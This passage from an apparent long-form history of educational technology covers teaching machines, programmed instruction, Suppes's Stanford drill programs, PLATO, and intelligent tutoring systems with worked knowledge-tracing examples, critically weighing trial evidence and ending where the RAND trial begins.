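Donald Dessart ran a better-controlled trial with 80 able students, whose average IQ was 121. He randomly assigned them to seven groups, which studied infinite series for about a week. A teacher taught one group, and the other six used linear or branching versions of a 200-item program, some with a teacher's help. The taught class scored significantly higher than three of the six program groups. It also did better than the branching groups combined, but not significantly better than the linear groups. However, it had spent more time on the subject than some of the other groups, and the differences were no longer significant once Dessart adjusted for this.

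In Norfolk, Virginia, Frank Banghart and colleagues compared programmed and ordinary arithmetic lessons for a year, with 195 fourth-graders in six classes. The programmed classes scored significantly higher on a standardised arithmetic test. This is one of the more encouraging results, because the novelty of a program should wear off over that time. But Maltby found no account of how the researchers had formed the classes or whether the pupils had been equal at the start. The programmed classes also had a teacher in the room throughout who helped with the instruction, so the program supplemented the teacher rather than replacing them.

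Pressey, by then in his seventies, thought many of the favourable trials were poor evidence and devised an experiment to make the point. He took 54 frames from a psychology program that Skinner had written with James Holland. With the blanks filled in, the frames made about 1,100 words of repetitive prose. Pressey rewrote them as an ordinary passage of about 360 words, and colleagues agreed that it covered the same material. He then tested psychology and education students in groups of about 31. Their average scores were as follows.

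| What students studied | Psychology students | Education students |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Skinner and Holland's frames | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Pressey's short passage | 6.0 | 10.5 |
| The passage and seven self-marking questions | 9.3 | 12.4 |

The education students learned as much from the passage as from the frames, in one-fifteenth of the time. The psychology students learned less from the passage alone, but with the seven questions added, both groups did better than students who had worked through the frames. Pressey concluded that learning from text was "a progressive process of cognitive clarification and integration" rather than an accumulation of small reinforced responses. A student at Skinner's machine sees one frame at a time, while a reader with a whole page in view can skim familiar material and go back to the rest.

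The experiment was very short, and Pressey chose the frames and wrote the passage himself. But he deliberately used the same kind of design as the trials he was criticising, in which researchers rewrote a few textbook pages as frames and reported that students learned more from them. His result is a serious problem for the claim, which Time attributes to Skinner, that any subject with a logical structure could be "taught in half the time with half the effort." That might be true compared with a slow lecture or a badly written textbook, but here a short, well-written page was much faster than the program.

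Researchers published hundreds of comparisons in the 1960s, and Molenda says they tended to favour programmed instruction over ordinary teaching. He offers several reasons unrelated to frames or reinforcement. The experimental lessons often got more preparation than the ordinary ones, students enjoyed the novelty, and authors had tested and revised the programs before the trial began. A school could expect to keep only the last of these advantages.

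*Individualized Systems of Instruction in Secondary Schools (1983)* combined 51 studies and found that individualised teaching had only a small effect on achievement, and no significant effect on self-esteem, critical thinking or attitudes to the subject. Because it covers individualised teaching in general, it is only indirect evidence about Skinner's or Crowder's programs. Its results were "strikingly different" from those for colleges, where students may be better at working alone. Weatherly (2015) cites three other reviews, from 1978 to 1982, as evidence that programmed instruction had become more effective as authors improved their methods. Even so, the effect found in secondary schools was much smaller than halving the time needed to learn a subject.

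The individual principles of Skinner's theory held up less well than the programs as a whole. According to Molenda, small steps and a fixed order proved unnecessary, and for many kinds of learning the feedback did not have to be immediate. Being told the right answer was not a dependable reward, because people lose interest in it with repetition. Composing answers also mattered less than Skinner had thought. Lawrence Stolurow and his colleague Walker had 56 people study statistics from a program, some writing their answers and others only thinking them. Both groups learned and remembered about the same amount, but those who only thought their answers finished sooner.

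### The boom and its end

None of this was clear when the boom began. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. A year later the American government began spending heavily on education, especially in science and mathematics, and school equipment budgets grew. In 1961 Time magazine suggested that programmed learning might be the first real innovation in teaching since movable type, and said thousands of young people were trying it.

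Buyers had a wide choice of machines. The Min/Max, from Grolier and Teaching Machines Inc., cost $20, and students used a pencil eraser to move the paper through it. The Didak 501 followed Skinner's design and cost $157.50. Crowder's AutoTutor Mark II held up to 5,000 frames on microfilm and cost $1,250. Schools that bought any of these machines still needed programs, and few tested programs covered a full-year course.

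Publishers soon found that they could sell programs without machines. A book could print the answer on the next page, or further down the same page for the reader to cover. Crowder's "scrambled books" sent readers to different pages depending on their answers. Skinner had rejected workbooks because neighbouring frames often reveal each other's answers, and he wanted a record of each response that students could not tamper with. He also thought the mechanical and economic problems of building machines were easy to solve.

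Lewis Eigen, who wrote mathematics programs, tested whether the machine made a difference. He gave 77 eighth-grade boys the same 65 frames, with some boys using a machine and the rest using one of two kinds of book. The groups did equally well on a test soon afterwards and on another two weeks later. Maltby's account is inconsistent about how long they took, but it reports that the machine group was much slower. Eigen had only 18 machines. If each boy in the machine group had his own, the trial could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations. The lesson also lasted only about two hours, and boys might cheat more over a year. But the trial provided no evidence of a benefit, which a school would need before paying for a machine.

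The success of the books explains why the machines lost their market, but not why the number of new programmed titles later fell. In Britain that number grew faster and faster until 1966, then fell rapidly before levelling off. Molenda says the American market followed a similar path. Many of these titles were books, so the cost of machines can't have held them back.

The fall came when more programs were available than ever before, so a shortage doesn't explain it either. Poor quality may have been a bigger problem. A publisher in a hurry could put textbook sentences into frames, leave out some words, and skip the trials and revisions that made a program expensive. Time magazine had warned schools that a bad program was no better than a bad textbook. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the number of programs that went on sale untested is unknown.

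Boredom probably contributed. Even the enthusiastic report in Time said that two hours at a stretch was enough for anybody, and Molenda's point about ice cream suggests that the problem would get worse as a course went on. By 1964 Maltby had heard what he called gossip that schools in Virginia were locking their machines in a cupboard after a year. We can't tell from it whether the pupils were bored, the machines had broken or the teachers, some of whom opposed the machines from the start, had stopped using them.

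The most convincing explanation is that programs gave schools too little for the trouble of using them. Maltby concluded that programmed mathematics with a teacher could be as good as ordinary teaching, but found no evidence that it could replace the teacher or let one teacher take on more pupils. Schools therefore had to pay for programs on top of teachers' salaries. According to Molenda, large projects in Denver and on Long Island in the early 1960s similarly found that the materials worked but could not make schools much more efficient unless the schools reorganised their classes and routines.

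The armed forces had more to gain from programmed instruction than schools did. They pay their trainees, so they save money when trainees finish a course early and start work, whereas a pupil who finishes algebra early still has to attend school for the rest of the year. Air Force experiments in 1961 showed large savings in time and cost. The service required that at least 90% of a program's intended students achieve 90% of its objectives.

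## Lessons by computer: Stanford's drill programs and PLATO

Programmed books outsold teaching machines because schools saw little reason to pay for the machine. Computers offered a better reason, since they could store each pupil's answers and use them to choose the next day's work, whereas a book presents the same frames however the pupil did. A computer could also do this for many pupils at once, at terminals in several schools.

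Patrick Suppes, a philosopher at Stanford University, set up a laboratory there in 1963, with IBM's help, to teach mathematics to elementary-school pupils by computer, according to Pacific Standard's *The Intellectual Father of Personalized Education*. Three years later, in *The Uses of Computers in Education*, he predicted that in a few more years millions of schoolchildren would have what Alexander the Great had, "the personal services of a tutor as well-informed and responsive as Aristotle." Suppes thought the obstacle to private tuition was its cost, since nobody seriously disputed its merit, and that computers could already store the lessons and records it would require. The harder problem was knowing how to fit a lesson to a pupil.

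*Technology is knocking at the schoolhouse door* (Silberman, 1966) quoted a New York school superintendent who called public education "the last great stronghold of the manual trades." Pressey had made almost the same complaint in 1932.

### A day at the teletype

Suppes's team did much of its early work at an elementary school a few miles from Stanford. Eight classrooms each had a teletype, an electric typewriter connected by telephone line to the university's computer. Pupils took turns using it, each for five to ten minutes a day. At eight minutes each, a class of 30 would use its teletype for four hours a day. The teacher taught each topic first, and the computer supplied only practice.

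The pupil began by typing his or her name. The computer looked up the pupil's record and printed the number of the day's drill, such as 604032. The 6 stood for sixth grade, 04 for the fourth topic of the year, 03 for the third day on that topic, and 2 for the difficulty level, on a scale from one to five.

The teletype then printed the first exercise, perhaps asking for the least common multiple of 12 and 8, and the pupil usually had ten seconds to type an answer. If the answer was right, the teletype printed the next exercise. Otherwise it printed "WRONG" for a wrong answer or "TIME IS UP" for a late one, and repeated the exercise. If the second try also failed, it printed the correct answer and repeated the exercise once more so that the pupil could copy the answer. It then moved on, whether or not the pupil had copied it.

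A drill usually had 20 exercises and ended with a printed summary. In Suppes's example, the pupil got 14 right and 5 wrong and ran out of time on one, a score of 70%. Pupils who scored above 80% moved up a level the next day, those below 60% moved down, and the rest stayed at the same level, so the pupil in the example would do another drill at level 2.

In a block of lessons on adding fractions, pupils at level 1 added only fractions with the same denominator. On the first day, pupils at level 4 added fractions whose denominators differed by a factor of two, such as 1/4 + 1/8, and those at level 5 added fractions whose denominators differed by a factor of three to six, such as 1/2 + 1/6. Suppes admitted that his team had chosen the five levels and the 60% and 80% thresholds by "practical and pedagogical intuition," with no particular basis in theory.

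Suppes and Morningstar (1969), in *Computer-Assisted Instruction*, describe a later version with seven-day blocks that began and ended with a test. The first test set the starting level, one level for every 20 percentage points, so a pupil who scored 45% would start at level 3. A score of 85% on the first drill would raise the pupil to level 4 for the second, and a score of 55% on the second would return the pupil to level 3. The computer also set review exercises on each pupil's weakest earlier topic, so classmates could be reviewing different topics.

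This was more adjustment than Skinner's disk machine could make, since it gave every student the same 30 frames. But the whole class still worked on the same main topic each day, and the computer gave the same response to every wrong answer. A pupil who typed 96 for the least common multiple of 12 and 8 had probably multiplied the two numbers, and one who typed 4 had probably found the largest number that divides both. Both pupils would see "WRONG" and the same exercise again. Crowder's branching books could have explained each mistake separately. In VanLehn's terms, Suppes had greatly improved the outer loop but provided very little of the inner loop.

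### What the records were good for

The staff could also use the stored answers to see which exercises were causing trouble. In one set of results that Suppes printed, 26 pupils failed to answer question 7 and only two got it right, while 13 got question 9 right, although it was the exact reverse of question 7. A year-end achievement test could have shown that a class was weak in arithmetic, but not that nearly everyone was struggling with a particular way of posing a problem. Skinner's paper strips contained similar information, but only for someone who sat down and read them.

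With 5,000 pupils at the terminals, the Stanford system could easily print 1,000 pages of results a day. Suppes wanted to cut this to 25 or 30 pages. He worried that teachers and administrators would be "swamped" by summaries, and said his team was still learning which ones were useful.

As early evidence that drill worked, Suppes described six days of practice on 48 types of problem about the basic laws of arithmetic. Pupils saw each type every two days, always with new numbers. Their accuracy rose from 53% to over 90%, and the time they took for a day's 24 problems fell from 630 seconds to 279. Every pupil improved. Nobody explained anything to them during the six days, so the practice itself probably produced the gain. But Suppes measured the gain on the same 48 types they had practised. It also may not have lasted, since Pressey's students had improved quickly over successive runs too,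 but had forgotten the material a week later.

### California and Mississippi

Suppes and Morningstar therefore turned to the Stanford Achievement Test, a commercial test that, despite its name, the university did not produce. It reports scores as grade placements. A score of 4.7 means a pupil is doing as well as the average pupil seven months into fourth grade, so a gain of 1.0 is a normal year's progress. Pupils generally took the test in October and again in May. These are the gains in arithmetic computation in 1967–68.

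| Grade | California, computer drill | California, control | Mississippi, computer drill | Mississippi, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.74 | 1.42 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.05 | 2.03 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.10 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.88 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 2.02 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.13 |

Pupils with computer drill gained significantly more than those without it in all six grades in Mississippi, but only in grades 2, 3 and 5 in California. The Mississippi first-graders took their first test in February, so their gains cover only three months. Several of the differences are large. In third grade, for instance, a few minutes of drill a day added about half a year of progress in California and three-quarters of a year in Mississippi.

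Suppes and Morningstar suggested that the program looked better in Mississippi mainly because the control pupils there made less progress. The California schools were in fairly affluent neighbourhoods, and the researchers thought teachers in poorer areas tended to be less well trained. The table supports this explanation for grades 4 and 6, but in grades 2, 3 and 5 the Mississippi control pupils gained slightly more than the Californian ones. The big Mississippi advantages in grades 2 and 3 come from only 25 and 22 pupils with computer drill, so one or two good teachers could account for much of the difference.

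Teachers could differ in California too. Suppes and Morningstar do not describe randomly assigning pupils or classes, and in 1967–68 the distribution of pupils across schools prevented even matched comparisons. The year before, they had paired each of two schools that used the computer with a control school in the same district. In one pair, fourth-graders with computer drill gained 1.7 grades, compared with 1.0 in the control school, and sixth-graders gained 1.6, compared with 1.1.

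The results for the other pair were very different. Third-graders with computer drill did better than the control pupils, but the drill pupils gained less in fourth grade (0.9 against 1.4) and fifth grade (0.7 against 1.7). The researchers learned at the end of the year that this was because teachers at the control school had seen the October test results and added 25 minutes a day of arithmetic instruction and practice in those two grades.

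This accidental comparison is more informative about computer drill than most of the planned ones, because only here did the control pupils also get extra practice. Suppes and Morningstar accepted that 25 more minutes a day with a teacher could do more good than five to eight minutes at a terminal, but replied that the computer took no extra time from the teacher and much less from other subjects. This is fair, since 25 minutes a day is about two hours of a teacher's week. The teachers also gave three to five times as many minutes of practice, so the result doesn't show which kind was better per minute.

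After this, they made a modest case for the computer. They said a dedicated staff in a single school could do as well as anything Stanford offered, but the computer would deliver the practice every day in many schools, including those whose teachers were not very interested in mathematics and would be glad to hand the job over.

They also mentioned a fourth-grade class of 27 in rural Kentucky that had advanced seven months after a month and a half at the teletypes. No control school was available, so no one can tell how much of this was due to the drill. Evaluations of the courses that Suppes's company, Computer Curriculum Corporation, later sold to schools had a similar problem. *Evaluation Studies of CCC Elementary School Curriculums* acknowledges that none of the studies it collects made extensive comparisons between experimental and control groups.

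### Lessons that took over from the teacher

Drill was the simplest of three kinds of computer teaching that Suppes distinguished. The next was the tutorial program, which would take over the main responsibility for teaching a subject. At the Brentwood School in East Palo Alto, young children used the IBM 1500, a computer system designed for teaching. Each child had a screen, a keyboard, earphones and a light pen for pointing at the screen. Suppes thought spoken messages were crucial, because six-year-olds can understand much more than they can read.

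One tutorial sequence taught first-graders the words "top", "bottom", "first" and "last", which they needed to follow later instructions. The child learned to point the pen at a picture, then to touch a small box beside it. The program introduced "first" and "last", then "top" and "bottom", and finally combined them, for example by asking the child to point to the first animal at the top. Suppes expected a child with a large vocabulary and three years of nursery school and kindergarten to finish in one 30-minute session, while a child with neither might need four or five. If a child tried every branch of a lesson without mastering it, the program issued a "teacher call" and an adult came to help.

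The results at Brentwood were disappointing. A longer report, *Evaluation of Three Computer-Assisted Instruction Programs* (Suppes and Morningstar, 1969), found that the tutorial program produced a significant benefit over ordinary teaching only for slow learners in first grade. Matching a teacher would be an achievement for a program that did most of the teaching, and would matter a great deal if the program were cheaper, but this one needed a computer as well as a teacher in the room.

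Another program, in mathematical logic, came much closer to following a student's reasoning. It gave the student premises and a conclusion to prove, in one exercise using statements about moist air rising, cooling and forming clouds. The program accepted any of several correct routes to the conclusion. It checked each step as the student entered it, explained errors, and gave hints when the student was stuck. This is a true inner loop, in a subject where exact rules decide whether a step is valid. Schools did not normally teach the material, so Suppes and Morningstar had no ordinary class for comparison, and they called their evidence about students' progress anecdotal.

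The most favourable comparison came from a first-year Russian course at Stanford in 1967–68. Two of its four sections agreed to spend about 50 minutes a day at a terminal with a Cyrillic keyboard instead of going to class. They still did homework and used the language laboratory. In the autumn examination, these students made an average of 15.8 errors on the questions that both groups answered, compared with 49.0 for the ordinary sections. The difference was small and not significant in winter, but in spring the computer students averaged 53.0 errors and the ordinary sections 71.1.

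Of the 30 students who started the computer course, 22 finished the year, compared with 12 of the 38 in the ordinary sections. This makes the spring result more impressive, because weaker students had tended to leave the ordinary sections, which should have raised the average there. But the groups were small, students were not randomly assigned to them, and the test was the course's own examination. A different teacher in the ordinary sections might have changed both the errors and the dropout rate. The second-year results are harder to use because the article repeats the averages of 53.0 and 71.1 for a different examination, probably by mistake.

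Suppes's third kind of program was the dialogue system, in which a student could ask questions freely. The comparison with Aristotle requires this kind of program, which in 1966 existed only as elementary prototypes. If an economics student asked why demand curves are always convex to the origin, Suppes wrote, the program would need both the information for an answer and the ability to recognise exactly what the student was asking, which meant understanding the meaning of a sentence. For young children, who couldn't type their questions, it would also need to understand speech.

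Even if designers had built such a program, they would not have known how best to teach with it. Suppes listed basic questions that psychology had not settled, including the best order for teaching the ideas of elementary mathematics and whether to tell students about each mistake immediately. He hoped the records from computer lessons would eventually supply the answers. His prediction of a few more years therefore depended on solving several large problems that he described accurately in the same article.

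### PLATO and the 35-cent hour

Cost was another obstacle. By 1971 a single computer could serve more than 500 pupils at once, according to *Cost and Performance of Computer-assisted Instruction for Education of Disadvantaged Children* (Jamison, Fletcher and colleagues, 1971). But in *Computer Assisted Instruction*, an overview of the field, Suppes noted that about 800 years passed between the first serious use of block printing in China and the widespread use of books in Western schools. On his more pessimistic days, he wondered whether schools could afford computers on a large scale before "well into the twenty-first century."

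Engineers at the University of Illinois thought they could do it much sooner by sharing a bigger computer among more people. Their system, PLATO, had grown from one terminal to several classrooms by its third version, and they planned 4,000 terminals for the fourth, PLATO IV. *Computer-Assisted Instruction For 35 An Hour* describes the new terminal as a black box twice the size of a bread box, with a keyboard and a screen about 12 inches square. An ordinary telephone line connected the terminal to a Control Data computer at the university.

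The plasma panel screen, developed at Illinois, was the main reason the cost forecast went as low as 35 cents per student hour. A plasma panel holds its picture by itself, so the computer has to send only the changes, which takes little computer time and little capacity on the telephone line.

Sharing a large computer lowers the cost of each student hour because the machine costs much the same whether it is busy or idle. If 4,000 terminals are each used for 2,000 hours a year, they provide eight million student hours, and every million dollars of annual cost adds 12.5 cents to the price of an hour. With 1,000 terminals, the same million dollars adds 50 cents. The forecast of 35 cents an hour therefore depended on thousands of terminals being installed and on students keeping them busy.

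They could do so only if there were enough lessons. Teachers and other authors could write lessons in PLATO's own programming language, TUTOR. The project had estimated that an hour of lesson material would take about 40 hours of work. A progress review in Creative Computing (1976) warned that this could be too low by a large factor, at least for teams writing lessons for other people's classes. The extra cost of lessons and technical problems had already delayed part of the project by a year and raised its total cost by about half.

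Even by the original estimate, 40 hours of work would cost $400 if an author earned $10 an hour. More than 1,100 students would have to take the lesson before the writing alone cost less than 35 cents per student. As with Skinner's programs, lessons would be cheap only if many colleges shared them.

Researchers kept arguing for years about PLATO's true cost. Daniel Alpert and Donald Bitzer, who led the work on PLATO, had published the original estimate in 1970. Greg Kearsley challenged it, while Fred Hofstetter defended the economics of PLATO at the University of Delaware. In *How Costly Are Computer-Based Instructional Systems*, Moore concluded that PLATO cost more than its supporters claimed and that computing, though expensive, was not the largest expense in such systems. If so, cheaper computers would lower the total cost less than the Illinois engineers had hoped.

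PLATO's users also built message boards and games on it. Smith and Sherwood's *Educational Uses of the PLATO Computer System* lists communication and scientific research alongside teaching as its uses. Thousands of people at connected terminals could reach one another as easily as they could reach a lesson, which had not been possible with a teaching machine or a programmed book.

### PLATO leaves the university

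The US National Science Foundation funded a public demonstration of PLATO IV from January 1972 to June 1976 (Propst, Slottow and colleagues, 1977, *Demonstration of the PLATO IV Computer-Based Education System*). It also supported a rival system, TICCIT, which taught algebra and writing in community colleges. Control Data, which had made PLATO's computer, then turned the research system into a commercial product. *PLATO System Overview* (Paulson, 1976) presents it to customers as a "multimedia computer-based educational delivery system."

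*The PLATO System* (Driscoll, 1987) treats PLATO as a successful innovation because it came into widespread use. That is a reasonable standard for a study of how new products spread, but it doesn't measure how much students learned. The bibliography in *Microcomputers for Basic and Vocational Skills* (Anzalone and Conrad, 1984) has some evidence on learning, in its summaries of PLATO projects in places as varied as an Illinois prison and Florida high schools.

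The Florida study of remedial mathematics courses in three high schools concluded that PLATO was effective and good value. A study of adult basic education in Oklahoma compared students who had not used PLATO over an 18-month period with those who had spent less than 20 hours on it in a subject and those who had spent more than 20. All three groups reached similar levels in mathematics and reading. Retention was perhaps somewhat better among PLATO users, but they spent much more time in class.

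The Oklahoma result is weak evidence against the idea that computers save students time. Students can reach 20 hours on a system only if they keep attending, so the third group was bound to include those who stayed longest. They may also have stayed because they had more to learn, in which case reaching the same level as the others would be a success for PLATO. Random assignment would have separated these possibilities.

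### Hundreds of studies

By the early 1980s there were too many studies for any single result to matter much, and reviewers had begun to combine them statistically, a method called meta-analysis. James Kulik and two colleagues found some 500 studies of computer teaching in colleges and kept 59 for a 1980 review. A 1983 review covered 51 evaluations in secondary schools. Anzalone and Conrad list both among the key works on the subject, along with a review of 30 evaluations in military training and a four-year study of computer lessons for disadvantaged pupils in Los Angeles elementary schools.

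Reviewers wanted an average because the individual studies on their list had varied results. In doctoral research on reading, Litman found that computer lessons helped pupils in grades 4 to 6 at relatively low cost, and Mravetz found a significant benefit in junior high schools. Annelli studied third- and fourth-graders in a city and found that neither total computer time nor the frequency of sessions made any difference. In a Louisiana project, adults who had computer lessons as a supplement gained 0.6 of a grade more than those who had none.

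Education Northwest's *School Improvement Research Series* reports that the best-supported finding on computers in schools is that students learn more when computer lessons are added to ordinary teaching than from ordinary teaching alone. This held for students of different ages and abilities and in different subjects. The result is stronger than programmed instruction had achieved in secondary schools, and it fits the Stanford comparisons well.

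Pupils who get computer lessons on top of ordinary teaching usually get more practice as well as a computer. To test whether the computer itself helps, a trial has to give the control pupils the same number of extra minutes with a teacher or a worksheet. Such a trial might find no advantage for the computer. In Suppes and Morningstar's accidental comparison, its advantage in those two grades disappeared once the control school's teachers added practice of their own. For a school that can't spare two hours of a teacher's week, the computer may still be the only practical way to provide the practice. Whether it is worth buying then depends on the cost of a terminal hour, which PLATO's supporters and critics could not agree on.

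## Software that follows the student's reasoning: intelligent tutoring systems

Suppes's drill program gave the same response to every wrong answer, and Crowder's books could explain a mistake only if an author had written a reply to it. Jaime Carbonell, a researcher at the Massachusetts company Bolt Beranek and Newman, proposed a program that would store knowledge of the subject and assemble questions and replies from it.

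### Stored frames and stored knowledge

*AI in CAI* (Carbonell, 1970) described SCHOLAR, a set of programs that drew on an organised store of facts, for example about geography. Carbonell contrasted it with frame-oriented teaching, in which an author enters all the text, questions and expected answers in advance.

Suppose a lesson covers the capitals of the 12 countries of South America. A student could confuse each country's capital with any of the other 11, so an author would have to write 132 replies to address every confusion specifically. A program that stores the 12 links between countries and capitals can produce all 132. If the student answers "Santiago" for Peru, the program can look up Santiago and reply that it is the capital of Chile. It can also answer the student's own questions about the capitals, which a frame-based lesson could do only if its author had foreseen them.

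Researchers at Carbonell's company later used SCHOLAR to test teaching strategies in three experiments. Students benefited most from going over the material a second time in greater depth. Being able to ask questions made only a small difference.

A program can teach capital cities from stored facts, but an algebra student has to learn what to do next. To follow that student's reasoning, a program needs to store methods as well as facts.

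### The four parts of a tutor

Kulik and Fletcher describe how researchers came to define an intelligent tutoring system by its parts. In the 1980s Fletcher listed three, and the psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues added a fourth.

- The subject model holds the concepts and rules that an expert uses to solve problems.
- The student model is a running estimate of what this particular student knows.
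- The teaching rules determine when to comment, what hint to give and which problem to set next.
- The interface is the means by which student and program communicate.

The interface matters because the student needs somewhere to enter each line of work. Suppes's drill program had a very simple student model, with one difficulty level for each topic, while an intelligent tutor usually keeps a separate estimate for every skill within the topic.

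### Model tracing: a rule for every step

Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built tutors for geometry, algebra and the programming language LISP. The group called them cognitive tutors because each contained a psychological model of how students solve problems. Anderson's theory, called ACT, treats a skill as a collection of if-then rules. One rule for algebra might be "If the equation has the form *a* times a bracket equals *b*, then divide both sides by *a*."

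The designers write rules for correct steps and "buggy" rules for common mistakes. In a process called model tracing, the program works out which steps the rules could produce from the student's current line, then compares them with what the student enters. An example is the equation 3(*x* + 4) = 27 with four possible next lines.

| Student's next line | Matching rule | Program's response |
|---|---|---|
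| *x* + 4 = 9 | Divide both sides by 3 | Accepts the step |
| 3*x* + 12 = 27 | Multiply both terms in the bracket by 3 | Accepts the step |
| 3*x* + 4 = 27 | Buggy: multiply only the first term | Flags the step and explains that the 3 applies to both terms |
| 3*x* + 7 = 27 | None | Flags the step without an explanation |

In the last line, the student seems to have added 3 and 4, a mistake the designers had not foreseen. A correct step they had not foreseen would also match nothing, and the program would flag it as an error. The tutor's quality therefore depends on how well its designers know the ways students solve problems.

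The program uses the same rules to give hints. If a student who has written 3*x* + 12 = 27 asks for help, the program finds a rule that applies to that line and suggests subtracting 12. A student who has written *x* + 4 = 9 gets a hint to subtract 4, so neither has to start again using the other's method.

*Intelligent Tutoring Goes To School in the Big City* (Koedinger, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) describes an algebra tutor of this kind, called PAT. In one problem, renting a truck costs $585 plus 13 cents a mile, and the student has to find how far $1,000 will go (about 3,192 miles). The first hint is that the cost depends on the distance and that the question gives the cost. If the student asks for another hint, PAT gives the relationship, cost = 0.13 × distance + 585. Further hints give more detail about the equation to set up and solve, though some students use such hints to avoid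 working out the answer.

PAT often flagged mistakes without comment, by changing the style of the student's text or turning a point on a graph grey. Koedinger and colleagues thought this made errors less embarrassing than they are in front of a class. If a mistake, such as swapping the *x* and *y* coordinates or entering a correct value in the wrong row of a table, matched a buggy rule, PAT added an explanation.

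In an experiment with the LISP tutor, Albert Corbett and Anderson varied how soon students received feedback. Students with the longest delay took three times as long to reach the same standard as those who got feedback immediately. This is a much clearer benefit than Freeman found with punchboards, perhaps because a mistake in the second line of a program can waste half an hour of work on the lines that follow, while a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question doesn't stop a student from answering the next one.

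### Knowledge tracing: an estimate for every rule

Model tracing follows the student through one problem. To decide what to set next, the tutor also needs to estimate which rules the student has learned. Corbett and Anderson did this with a method called knowledge tracing, which uses four probabilities for each rule:

- *P*, the current estimate that the student knows the rule
- *s*, the chance of a slip, meaning a wrong answer from a student who knows the rule
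- *g*, the chance of a correct guess from a student who doesn't
- *t*, the chance that a student who doesn't know the rule learns it from one attempt

After a correct answer, the program first revises its estimate by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

*P*(known | correct) = *P*(1 − *s*) / [*P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)*g*]

After a wrong answer, it uses the corresponding formula:

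*P*(known | wrong) = *Ps* / [*Ps* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *g*)]

In both cases it then allows for the possibility that the student learned something from the attempt:

new *P* = *P*(known | answer) + [1 − *P*(known | answer)] × *t*

Suppose *P* is 0.4, *s* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.1. Out of 100 such students, 40 know the rule and 36 of them answer correctly. The other 60 don't know it, but 12 of them guess correctly. Students who know the rule give 36 of the 48 correct answers, so a student who answers correctly has a 0.75 probability of knowing it. Adding *t* times the remaining 0.25 brings the estimate to 0.775.

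A wrong answer would come from 4 of the 40 students who know the rule and 48 of the 60 who don't. The probability that a student who answers wrong knows the rule is therefore 4/52, or about 0.077, which rises to 0.169 after the allowance for learning. The table shows the estimates for one student who gets everything right and another who makes a mistake on the first attempt.

| Attempt | All answers correct | First wrong, the rest correct |
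|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.775 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.852 |
| 4 | Not needed | 0.967 |

If the tutor counts a rule as mastered at 0.95, the first student just misses the threshold after two problems and stops after three. The second student needs four, only one more despite the early mistake, because three correct answers in a row are unlikely to be guesses.

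The number of correct answers required depends heavily on the thresholds and probabilities. With true-false questions, where *g* is 0.5, the same calculation requires five correct answers in a row instead of three. A tutor with several hundred rules needs estimates of these probabilities for each rule, and bad estimates will make students repeat what they know or leave a topic too early.

These formulas also don't account for forgetting. A student who reaches 0.989 in October still has an estimate of 0.989 in May if no problem since has used the rule. Given how quickly Pressey's students forgot, this is a serious omission in a system that decides when practice should end.

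The designers also have to divide the subject into the right rules. In PAT, a student who could write equations for lines with positive slopes but not negative ones would get more problems with negative slopes. That works only if the program treats the two as separate skills. With a single rule for all slopes, it would mix successes on positive slopes with failures on negative ones, and might set the wrong problems.

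### Algebra in Pittsburgh

The belief that intelligent tutors raise scores by a full standard deviation comes from early tests of these programs. Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson published an average gain of 1.0 standard deviations in 1997, which Kulik and Fletcher trace to three sources: the group's own work with the LISP tutor, a 1993 classroom study, and the Pittsburgh trial of PAT. They used the 1993 result for someone already experienced with such programs, and only the Pittsburgh results from tests that the researchers had written.

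The Pittsburgh trial took place in three city high schools in 1993–94. About half of the students were African-American and 15% went on to college. In 20 classes, 470 students took a new algebra course that local teachers had designed around practical problems, such as comparing truck rentals or calculating when logging would use up a forest. They used PAT in about 25 of their 180 lessons. The comparison group was 120 students in five ordinary algebra classes that did not use the tutor. The researchers also tested 35 students in two "scholars" classes, which schools reserved for students with good records.

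| Test | Ordinary algebra | New course and PAT | Scholars classes | Effect of new course and PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa Algebra Aptitude | 46% | 52% | 68% | 0.3 |
| Selected SAT mathematics questions | 27% | 32% | 42% | 0.3 |
| Problem situations (developer-made) | 22% | 39% | 38% | 0.7 |
| Representations (developer-made) | 15% | 37% | 12% | 1.2 |

The effect sizes compare the new course with ordinary algebra. Koedinger and colleagues expected their course to show its main benefits elsewhere, but they deserve credit for using standardised tests to check that students had not gained new skills at the expense of basic ones. The results suggest that basic skills did not suffer, although the difference on the SAT questions was not statistically significant.

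The two developer-made tests are harder to interpret. On the representations test, which asked students to translate between words, graphs and equations, the scholars classes did slightly worse than the ordinary ones, even though they had the strongest students in the study. The test therefore probably measured something the usual course hardly taught. The new course clearly taught it, but a large effect on such a test is weak evidence of how well PAT would teach the usual material.

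The figure of 1.2 also depends on which standard deviation is used. The comparison group's scores had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points and the PAT group's 32. Dividing the 22-point difference by the first gives 1.2, but dividing it by the standard deviation for both groups together gives about 0.76. What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016) used a later analysis of part of the same data and reported 0.71. The review excluded the problem-situations test because the groups that took it had not been similar enough at the start.

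The groups were not assigned at random, and many students missed the tests because absences were common near the end of the year. Only 287 of the 470 PAT students took the Iowa test. But the PAT group had slightly lower mathematics grades the year before, so it does not seem to have started with an advantage.

A bigger problem is that the trial changed two things at once. Students who used PAT for 25 lessons also followed a new course for the other 155. Koedinger and colleagues acknowledged this and said they would first find out whether the combination worked, then study the parts separately. A school that bought only the software could not expect the same results.

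### The RAND trial

PAT grew into Cognitive Tutor, a commercial program from Carnegie Learning. The US Department of Education gave the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, nearly $6 million to test the program's algebra course in ordinary schools. John Pane and his colleagues at RAND published the main results in 2014.

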